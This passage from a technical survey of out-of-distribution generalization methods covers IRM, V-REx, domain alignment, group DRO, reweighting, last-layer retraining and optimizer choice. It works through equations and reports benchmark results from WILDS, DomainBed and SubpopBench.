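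Matching feature distributions does harm when label proportions differ between domains, as Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, citing an analysis by Zhao and others. Suppose 50% of patches show tumour at one hospital and 10% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them predicts tumour for the same share $r$ of patches at both. Its error rates are then at least $|0.5-r|$ and $|0.1-r|$, which add up to at least 0.4, so the average error is at least 20%. C-DANN avoids this by matching within each class, but it still assumes that the mix of examples within each class is the same across domains.

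Matching features across domains can fail even when label proportions are equal. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, assumed equal proportions and measured how well a new classifier could separate the classes using a trained network's features. On Camelyon17, making features more alike across hospitals made them less useful at unseen hospitals. On Colored MNIST, most methods made features alike only in the training domains.

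### One classifier for every domain

IRM looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible in every domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w} \sum_d R_d(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ for every } d.$$

Unlike CORAL, this allows the distribution of the features to change, as long as their relation to the label does not.

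The constraint contains an optimization problem for each domain, which makes it hard to use with SGD. Penalizing the distance between $w$ and each domain's best classifier seems natural but works badly. When the network shrinks a spurious feature, each domain's best classifier increases its weight on that feature to compensate, so the penalty jumps when the feature reaches exactly zero instead of falling smoothly. IRMv1, the practical version in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, multiplies the network's output $f$ by a number $w$ and measures how steeply each domain's loss changes at $w=1$:

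$$\Omega = \frac{1}{m}\sum_d \left(\left.\frac{\partial R_d(w f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

A slope of zero means that making the network more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that domain.

### IRMv1 on Colored MNIST

Suppose a classifier uses one feature and outputs $a$ or $-a$, so it assigns its prediction a probability of $q = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. If the feature agrees with the label at rate $p_d$, the slope of the logistic loss is $a(q-p_d)$. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other. ERM with colour alone would choose $q=0.85$, which is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second. Shape agrees 75% of the time in both, so $q=0.75$ gives a slope of zero in both.

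The table assumes unlimited data and a network that can read both features perfectly. Losses and penalties are averages over the two training domains.

| Classifier | Loss | Slopes in the two domains | Penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of colour and shape (ERM) | 0.354 | 0.058, −0.058 | 0.0033 | 10% |
| Colour only | 0.423 | 0.087, −0.087 | 0.0075 | 10% |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0, 0 | 0 | 75% |

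The shape-only classifier's loss is 0.208 higher than that of ERM's solution, so its penalized loss is lower only if $\lambda$ exceeds $0.208/0.0033$, or about 62. Even then, a classifier that uses colour slightly has a still lower penalized loss, and $\lambda$ must be much larger to make that use negligible.

In the original experiment, IRMv1 raised test accuracy from ERM's 17.1% to 66.9% but lowered accuracy on the training domains from 87.4% to 70.8%. The 49.8-point gain has a standard error of about 0.8 over ten runs. IRMv1 came within about 6 points of the network trained on grey images. In DomainBed, however, IRM lost its advantage when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings without labels from the test domain.

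### Equal risks

V-REx penalizes the variance of the losses across domains:

$$\Omega = \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m).$$

The reasoning is that the test domain may differ from the training domains in the same way that they differ from each other, but by more. In the example above, the colour-only classifier has a loss of 0.51 when colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and 0.34 when it agrees 90% of the time. The loss is linear in this rate, so extrapolating to the test domain, where colour agrees 10% of the time, gives a loss of 1.72. The shape-only classifier has a loss of 0.56 in every domain. V-REx therefore accepts a higher loss in both training domains to keep the loss equal across domains.

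Krueger and colleagues expect V-REx to beat IRM when the input distribution also changes. If the input distribution changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not, there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM, whereas V-REx can make a small network devote more of its capacity to rare inputs. IRM should do better when some domains have noisier labels. V-REx penalizes differences in loss whether they come from noise or underfitting, so it could make predictions worse at a hospital with clean labels just to match the loss at a hospital with noisy ones.

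### Agreeing gradients

At ERM's solution on Colored MNIST, the average gradient is zero only because the gradients from the two training domains cancel. Fish and Fishr try to avoid such compromises by comparing gradients across domains.

Fish favours weights at which the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of two domains have a large inner product, so that a step that helps one domain also helps the other. It takes ordinary gradient steps on one domain after another and then moves the original weights part of the way to the result. To see why this works, take one step of size $\eta$ on each domain. The second gradient is measured after the first step, and averaging over the two possible orders gives a total movement of approximately

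$$-\eta(g_1+g_2) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The first term is the usual ERM update, and the second increases the inner product.

Fishr computes a separate gradient for each example in the final classifier. If $v_d$ is the vector of variances of these gradients in domain $d$ and $\bar v$ is its mean over domains, the penalty is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{m}\sum_d \|v_d-\bar v\|^2.$$

### How many domains IRM needs

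Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM with unlimited data from each domain. In their model, core features have the same Gaussian distribution given the label in every domain, while the means and variances of $d_e$ spurious features vary. When the inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM's best solution uses only core features if and only if there are more than $d_e$ training domains. With three training hospitals, as in Camelyon17, this condition holds only if there are at most two spurious features.

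With fewer domains, IRM can still rely on spurious features. Suppose there are two training domains and two spurious features, each with independent noise of variance 1. The first feature averages $2y$ in one domain and 0 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Neither has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages $2y$ with a variance of 2 in both domains. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, so IRM's constraint allows it, and using it lowers the training loss. If both features average $-2y$ in a new domain, the sum predicts the wrong label.

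When the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features, more domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only core features near the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. In one version, with 100 spurious features, it differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than 4 in a million training examples, so its penalty is almost the same. In a domain far enough from all the training domains, it matches ERM on almost every example, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy can be close to zero. The same argument applies to V-REx and similar penalties.

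This proves that the penalty cannot rule out such a predictor, but not that SGD would find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had already observed that two training domains were often enough in their experiments, although their theory required many more. They suggest that in some problems no non-core feature can satisfy the constraint in two different domains.

### Repairs

*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) modifies V-REx to penalize the square root of the variance and derives a scheme for choosing $\lambda$ from theory. It shows that, under certain conditions, this finds a predictor that is stable across domains.

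*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) adds a second set of features to IRM. The first set must use the same classifier in every domain, while the second may use a different one in each. Together the two sets must capture all the information the input contains about the label, and a further penalty makes them independent of each other within each class. This is meant to stop IRM from leaving out useful core features. Salaudeen and Koyejo report average accuracy similar to that of other methods and better accuracy in the worst domain.

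They also prove that these conditions identify exactly the core features, but the proof does not cover coincidences like the one in the two-domain example. In that example, the sum and difference of the two spurious features are independent within each class, so the sum could join the first set and the difference could form the second. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their method can fail when spurious features alone give a stable predictor. The fix therefore still depends on training domains that differ enough.

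### Results on WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared CORAL, IRM and Group DRO with ERM on the WILDS datasets. The last three columns give the change from ERM, in percentage points where the metric is accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | +1.8 | −15.9 | −7.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | −10.8 | −6.1 | −1.9 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | −1.5 | −21.7 | −6.9 |
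| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision | 27.2% | −9.3 | −11.6 | −4.8 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2% | – | – | −3.3 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | +9.6 | +10.3 | +14.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3% | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.45 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8% | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Py150 | 67.9% | −2.0 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

Apart from CivilComments, where all three methods gave more weight to rare groups, CORAL's result on iWildCam is the only improvement in 25 comparisons. That improvement is about 2.4 times its standard error if each method had three runs, which is weak evidence for the best of 25 results.

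Koh and colleagues chose the penalty strengths and stopping times on domains that were in neither the training nor the test data, so in-distribution model selection cannot explain the failures. But a weak enough penalty roughly reproduces ERM, so IRM's loss of 21.7 points on RxRx1 suggests that they did not try one. The largest losses in the table may therefore be due more to tuning than to the methods.

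### Sensor and multimodal data

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* tests networks that recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The researchers ran more than 410,000 experiments on four types of network, holding out either one of six datasets or one of four positions on the body for testing. With settings chosen on the training domains, none of the twelve alternatives to ERM was significantly better on average in either test, and several were significantly worse on new datasets.

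The next table averages over every hyperparameter setting in the search, so it shows how risky each method is when poorly tuned, not its best performance.

| Method | New dataset: runs above ERM | New dataset: mean change | New position: runs above ERM | New position: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 32.9% | −2.0 points | 52.1% | 0.0 points |
| V-REx | 21.2% | −7.0 points | 52.1% | −1.0 points |
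| Fish | 35.1% | −1.8 points | 62.2% | +1.4 points |
| Fishr | 30.6% | −2.3 points | 54.0% | +0.3 points |
| Group DRO | 31.4% | −1.6 points | 52.7% | +0.4 points |

Combining methods gave larger gains, but the penalties do not seem to explain them. Fishr and ERM both reached 69.1% on new datasets when the network also used DDG, an architecture change that adapts the network's filters to each input.

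An adversarial method did better in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares nine methods, each with the same number of tuning trials, on data that combine signals such as video and sound. The method, JAT, applies gradient reversal, as DANN does, to the features of each signal and to the combined features. With all signals in use, JAT was more accurate than ERM on 11 of 12 held-out domains. The gain averages 1.6 points, with a *t*-interval over domains from about 0.6 to 2.7. The domains are not fully independent, since any two tests on the same dataset can share training data.

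In Dong and colleagues' tests on diagnosing motor faults, the best method, MOOSA, scored 78.2% and ERM scored 69.9%. That 8.3-point gain does not fit their description of specialized methods' gains over ERM as marginal. But it is not evidence for penalizing differences between domains, because MOOSA mainly adds training tasks such as predicting one signal from another. JAT gained 1.0 points over ERM on the same data.

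### Why pooling is hard to beat

In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain why ERM on the pooled data does so well on standard benchmarks. They assume that training and test domains are drawn at random from one population and that the goal is low average error across it. If one classifier is the best possible in every domain, it is also the best for the pooled population. A large enough network trained with ERM on enough domains can then approach that classifier, and even knowing the test domain would not help. Most image benchmarks are probably close to this case, since a picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photograph or a sketch.

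Pooling loses accuracy when the best prediction for the same input differs between domains, for example when two people disagree about whether a sentence is positive. Zhu and colleagues call this posterior drift, and they measure how much a classifier could gain from information about the domain, such as an annotator's age. Suppose that, given this information, the most likely label is always at least $\gamma$ more probable than the next. Suppose also that two random draws of the information for the same input have different most likely labels with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then the best classifier that uses the information has an error rate at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$ lower than the best pooled classifier. With $\gamma=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, the difference is at least 9 percentage points.

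Penalties favour a single classifier for everyone, so they do not provide the gain that comes from tailoring predictions to each person. On sentences rated by many annotators, ERM scored 49.1%, CORAL 48.4%, IRM 48.1% and Group DRO 49.1%. Adding each annotator's profile to the input raised ERM's accuracy to 90.5%. That figure needs replication, since D3G, another method that uses the profiles, reached only 54.2%. On Amazon reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. These extra reviews are unlabelled test data, so that comparison is closer to domain adaptation.

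### When a penalty should win

The argument for pooling does not cover a test domain that lies outside the population of training domains, such as the one with reversed colours in Colored MNIST. A penalty can beat ERM there, but the theory and experiments suggest several conditions:

- The spurious feature's relation to the label varies between training domains, while the core feature's relation stays the same.
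- The training domains are numerous and different enough that no combination of spurious features looks stable across them.
- The shift is large enough to make the spurious feature harmful, not just less useful.
- Whatever the penalty equalizes really is equal for a good classifier. CORAL and DANN need similar label proportions, and V-REx needs similar levels of noise.
- The network does not fit every training example with near certainty. If it does, all losses and gradients are close to zero, and so are the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, even if the network relies on a spurious feature.
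- The validation data include a domain where the spurious feature fails, so that model selection can find a strong enough $\lambda$.

Colored MNIST can meet all of these conditions except the last, because colour is a good predictor in both training domains.

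## Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest remedy for a subpopulation shift is to give the rare groups more weight in training. In Waterbirds, for example, the 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land, so errors on those 56 hardly affect the average loss.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

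$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta).$$

Here $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest average loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, alternate between updating the group weights and taking an SGD step on the network:

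$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q R_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q R_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta R_g.$$

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 2.0. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, one step raises the second group's weight from 50% to 54%, and ten steps at the same losses raise it to 86%. The run time differs from ordinary SGD's by less than 5%.

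The table shows test accuracies for ResNet-50s that they trained in three ways.

| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong $L_2$ penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
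| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong $L_2$ penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularization, the networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so all the group losses were close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. A much stronger $L_2$ penalty kept the networks from fitting all the training images. On Waterbirds, ERM then fitted the rare groups poorly, with 35.7% training accuracy on the worst one, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

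The gain of 63.3 points in the second row is misleading because the penalty had made ERM worse. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. If the drop in accuracy on CelebA is spread evenly over everyone except blond men, group DRO is more accurate overall once blond men make up more than about 5% of the inputs. They made up 0.85% of the training data.

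Most of the gain came from sampling every group equally often. Group DRO beat equal sampling by 3.4 and 5.6 points, no more than about twice the standard errors of those differences. Its advantage was clear on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature there is negation words, which often appear in contradictions. Group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 64.8% for equal sampling and 66.4% for ERM.

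Accuracy also falls more between training and test on rare groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

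Group DRO assumes that the test groups appear in training, which may be why it did not help on the WILDS tasks with new domains.

### Why weights lose their effect

In the two-feature example, weighting the groups equally removes the initial pull toward the spurious feature. It does not change the maximum-margin solution, which training approaches once the classifier fits every example.

To see how the effect fades, let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$ for weights of length 1, and let $r$ be the actual length. For large $r$, an example with importance weight $v_i$ contributes a loss of about

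$$v_i\,e^{-r m_i} = e^{-r\left(m_i - \frac{\ln v_i}{r}\right)}.$$

Weighting an example by $v_i$ is therefore equivalent to reducing its margin by $(\ln v_i)/r$. Balancing the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds requires a weight of about 62, which reduces the margin by 0.83 when $r=5$ but by only 0.08 when $r=50$. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) describe this process formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

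Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the same fading in several kinds of network. Importance weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough epochs most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. $L_2$ regularization restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained image networks with SGD and text networks with AdamW. They then compared the best results overall with the best from runs that had weak weight decay and no early stopping. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

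| Method | All settings | Weak regularization only | Lead over ERM, all settings | Lead over ERM, weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% | – | – |
| Sampling groups equally | 78.4% | 66.4% | 4.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 7.0 points | 6.1 points |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% | 5.3 points | 13.2 points |

Equal sampling lost about half its lead, as the theory predicts, but group DRO kept most of its own. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds, group DRO also beat ERM by 16.9 points even though both networks fitted every training image, so weights can still matter at zero training error. One reason is that real training stops long before it reaches the maximum-margin solution. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) trained final layers for ten times the usual number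 of steps and found them still far from that solution.

How much the effect of weighting fades also depends on the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the exponential tail of the usual loss with a polynomial one. If an example's loss falls like $(r m_i)^{-\alpha}$, weighting it by $v_i$ has the same effect as dividing its margin by $v_i^{1/\alpha}$, however large $r$ becomes. In tests on imbalanced image data, weighting worked significantly better with this loss than with the usual one.

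### Balancing by subsampling

Subsampling requires a group label for every training example. It randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains with ERM on what is left. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set.

Discarding examples, unlike reweighting them, can change the maximum-margin solution. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing groups by discarding examples lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails. In such data, large groups tend to contain more extreme examples, which can determine where the boundary lies.

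Idrissi and colleagues gave every method 50 random hyperparameter combinations. Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 85.5% to 89.1% on Waterbirds and from 79.7% to 85.6% on CelebA. It took about 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for ERM and group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, subsampling scored 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain a negation word, and balancing discards more than 95% of the data to remove a correlation that affects few examples.

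Balancing the two classes needs no group labels. Sampling the classes equally often gave an average of 76.2% over the four datasets, 2.7 points above ERM, but subsampling them gave an average of 69.6%, 3.9 points below ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling classes can discard most of an already rare group.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice uses the mistakes of one network to find examples that deserve more weight. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe these steps:

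1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, so that it does not memorize the rare examples.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network with ERM on the full dataset, repeating each collected example a fixed number of times.

Training needs no group labels, but choosing the number of epochs and repetitions requires a validation set with group labels. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the collected examples, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each collected image with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the method seems to work by changing the balance between groups.

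Worst-group accuracy rose by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% and 40.6%, below their ERM baseline. On Waterbirds, a labelled validation set of only 119 images was enough to reach 86.9%, but half that number gave 76.0%.

Liu and colleagues measured an average gain of 16.2 points over four datasets, but Idrissi and colleagues found a gain of 0.6 points on the same four when they used a better-tuned baseline.

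### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting, which leaves most of the network unchanged:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original training data.
2. Discard its final linear layer and freeze the rest.
3. Subsample a validation set with group labels until every group is the same size.
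4. Train a new final layer on these examples, with a penalty that favours using few features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

The method needs group labels only for the validation set, but uses them for training as well as tuning. The table compares it with the other methods, each measured against the ERM baseline in its own study.

| Method | Study | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Change in average accuracy |
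|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | Training and validation | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% | −3.5, −2.0 points |
| Subsampling groups | Idrissi and colleagues | Training and validation | 85.5% → 89.1% | 79.7% → 85.6% | – |
| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | Validation | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% | −4.0, −7.6 points |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | Validation | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% | −3.9, −4.0 points |

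The ERM baselines differ by 21.8 points on Waterbirds and 32.8 on CelebA, so the gains cannot be compared across rows. Recent papers still put scores with different baselines side by side. *SAGE* (2026), for example, lists these same worst-group scores for Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining in its results table.

### What the retrained layer reveals

Like a linear probe, the new layer can only use features the network already has, so its success suggests that standard training had learned the core feature but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with ordinary backgrounds to 93.7% with grey ones. Even for a network whose training data had no birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

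Those networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied the bird features. But the same pattern appeared in networks trained from random weights on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a vehicle. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier on the frozen features could recognize the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always agreed, the features lacked much of the information about the vehicle. A few exceptions in the training data can therefore be enough for a network to learn a complex core feature, even if the network does not rely on that feature.

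Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common examples in both the original training data and the data for the new layer. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the new layer's data was better balanced than the original data.

Groups can also be balanced without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label, and also balances the classes. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $p=0.1$ counts about 30 times as much as one from the same class with $p=0.95$. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's gains to the extra weight on rare groups.

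### Classifiers on intermediate layers

Besides the probes described earlier, Uselis and Oh trained a classifier on each layer of frozen networks, using only the original training data and without balancing the groups. They chose the best layer using the validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNets. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious features.

| Dataset | Retrained last layer | Best earlier layer | Gain |
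|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 7.7 points |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 26.0 points |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 25.2 points |

Choosing the layer and hyperparameters still requires validation data from the shifted distribution. When Uselis and Oh also trained the classifiers on the whole Waterbirds validation set, the earlier layers' advantage vanished, with the second-to-last layer scoring 94.0% and the last 93.9%. With 3% of that data or less, earlier layers were 5.7 points ahead.

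One explanation is that the last layers become too specialized to the training examples. Uselis and Oh found that, for rare groups, test images lay farthest from training images of the same group in the last layer, perhaps because the network had memorized the few training examples. Users may not have to pick a single layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected features from all layers and also improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

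### Results across twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, which compares 20 methods on 12 image, text and medical datasets. The researchers gave each method 16 tuning trials and reran the best settings with three seeds. In the hardest version, neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, so methods that need group labels used class labels instead.

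Last-layer retraining gained more than ten points on Waterbirds, CelebA and two chest X-ray datasets. The table separates these four datasets from the other eight.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all 12 | Gain over ERM, those four | Gain over ERM, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | – | – |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% | 4.8 points | −2.1 points |
| Sampling classes equally | 64.3% | 13.7 points | −0.2 points |
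| Group DRO, by class | 64.5% | 14.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Classifier retraining on class-balanced training data | 66.1% | 16.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Last-layer retraining, by class | 66.2% | 20.2 points | −0.6 points |

The average gain from last-layer retraining is 6.3 points, but a *t*-interval over the 12 datasets runs from about −1 to 14. All four datasets with large gains have unequal class sizes, which balancing by class directly addresses.

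More generally, the effect of balancing depended on the kind of shift. Balancing the data for the final classifier added 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance. It made no difference when an attribute, such as a demographic group, was simply rare, and it lowered results by 0.4 points when the test set had attributes absent from training. For rare attributes, balancing the data used to learn the features added 1.1 points. ERM's features are therefore good enough for some subpopulation shifts but not all.

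### Choosing settings and counting the cost

Group labels can matter more for model selection than for training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, can avoid most of this loss. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that stopping training at the highest worst-class accuracy gave results 1.8 points below those from selecting by worst-group accuracy, compared with 15.0 points below when stopping at the highest overall accuracy. The worst-class rule still lost 5.0 points on CelebA, so a small validation set with group labels remains useful.

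Higher worst-group accuracy can also mean more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that it was associated with lower precision for the class with the lowest precision. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and reweighting raises the share of them a model detects from 50% to 80% but lowers accuracy on healthy patients from 98% to 85%. Worst-group accuracy rises by 30 points, but average accuracy falls from 93.2% to 84.5%, and precision for the disease class (the share of positive predictions that are correct) falls from 74% to 37%.

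Giving a group more weight also assumes that its few training examples resemble its test examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when the rare group itself changes, for example when its mix of bird species shifts in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. On CelebA, PDE's accuracy dropped by about 34.7%, although it was one of the strongest methods on the original test set.

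## Changing the optimizer and averaging weights

Some interventions leave the data and loss unchanged and alter only how training turns gradients into final weights. These include replacing plain SGD with another optimizer and averaging weights from several points in training or from several runs. Both are easy to add to ERM because they don't need domain or group labels, but they add no information about which features are spurious.

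### Three update rules

Let $W_t$ be one of the network's weight matrices and $G_t$ the gradient of the mini-batch loss with respect to it. SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that several developers now use for large language models, all keep a running average of the gradient, $M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)G_t$. They differ in what they do with it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SGD:}\quad & W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, M_t\\
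\text{Adam:}\quad & W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat S_t}+\epsilon}\\
\text{Muon:}\quad & W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, P_tQ_t^\top, \quad\text{where } M_t = P_t\Sigma_tQ_t^\top
\end{aligned}$$

In Adam, $S_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient, the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the division is entry by entry. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately from this update. Muon uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the size of each in $\Sigma_t$. Muon discards these sizes, so the update is equally large in every direction.

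Suppose the first gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ has size 4 along the direction $(1,1)$ and size 2 along $(1,-1)$, so SGD moves twice as far along the first direction as along the second. Adam divides each entry by its own size, which leaves a matrix of ones, so it moves only along $(1,1)$. Muon's update is the identity matrix, which moves equally far along both directions.

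This balance does not remove a spurious correlation. In the earlier two-feature example, the first SGD step increases the core weight by $0.5\eta$ and the spurious weight by $0.8\eta$. Adam makes the two increases equal, while Muon keeps their ratio because a single row of weights has only one direction. After one step, $yf$ for the minority is $-1.1\eta$ with SGD, $-\eta$ with Adam and about $-1.2\eta$ with Muon, so all three misclassify the minority.

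Muon applies only to weight matrices. Biases, embeddings and the final classifier need another optimizer, which a tester should name.

### SGD against Adam

The largest comparison of optimizers favours SGD. Naganuma and colleagues (*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2022) trained more than 20,000 models, with a wide hyperparameter search, on image and text tasks from DomainBed, WILDS and a benchmark with altered photo backgrounds. Adam and other adaptive optimizers did worse on OOD data than SGD with or without momentum. ID accuracy did not differ significantly, so SGD's OOD advantage is not explained by its producing a better model overall.

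*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) collects DomainBed scores that show smaller differences between optimizers. All the scores are for ERM with a pretrained ResNet-50. They come from an earlier study, except for the row for GENIE, the paper's own optimizer. SAM and FAD are optimizers designed to find flat regions of the loss.

| Optimizer | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
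|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 87.8% | 80.7% | 69.7% | 52.0% | 44.1% | 66.9% |
| FAD | 88.2% | 78.9% | 69.2% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 65.3% |
| SAM | 85.3% | 78.2% | 68.0% | 45.7% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Adam | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 44.4% | 43.0% | 63.3% |
| SGD | 79.9% | 78.1% | 68.5% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 62.9% |

Adam's average is 0.4 points higher than SGD's, but only because of PACS. SGD is ahead on the other four datasets, by 0.6 points on average.

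SGD's score also depends heavily on the training set-up. In Cho and colleagues' own runs on Office-Home, SGD reached 51.3% after DomainBed's usual 5,000 steps and 63.9% after 15,000, compared with 68.5% after 5,000 steps in the table. The 17-point difference between the two 5,000-step scores is far larger than any gap between optimizers in the table. A learning rate that is too low for SGD would explain why it was still improving after 5,000 steps.

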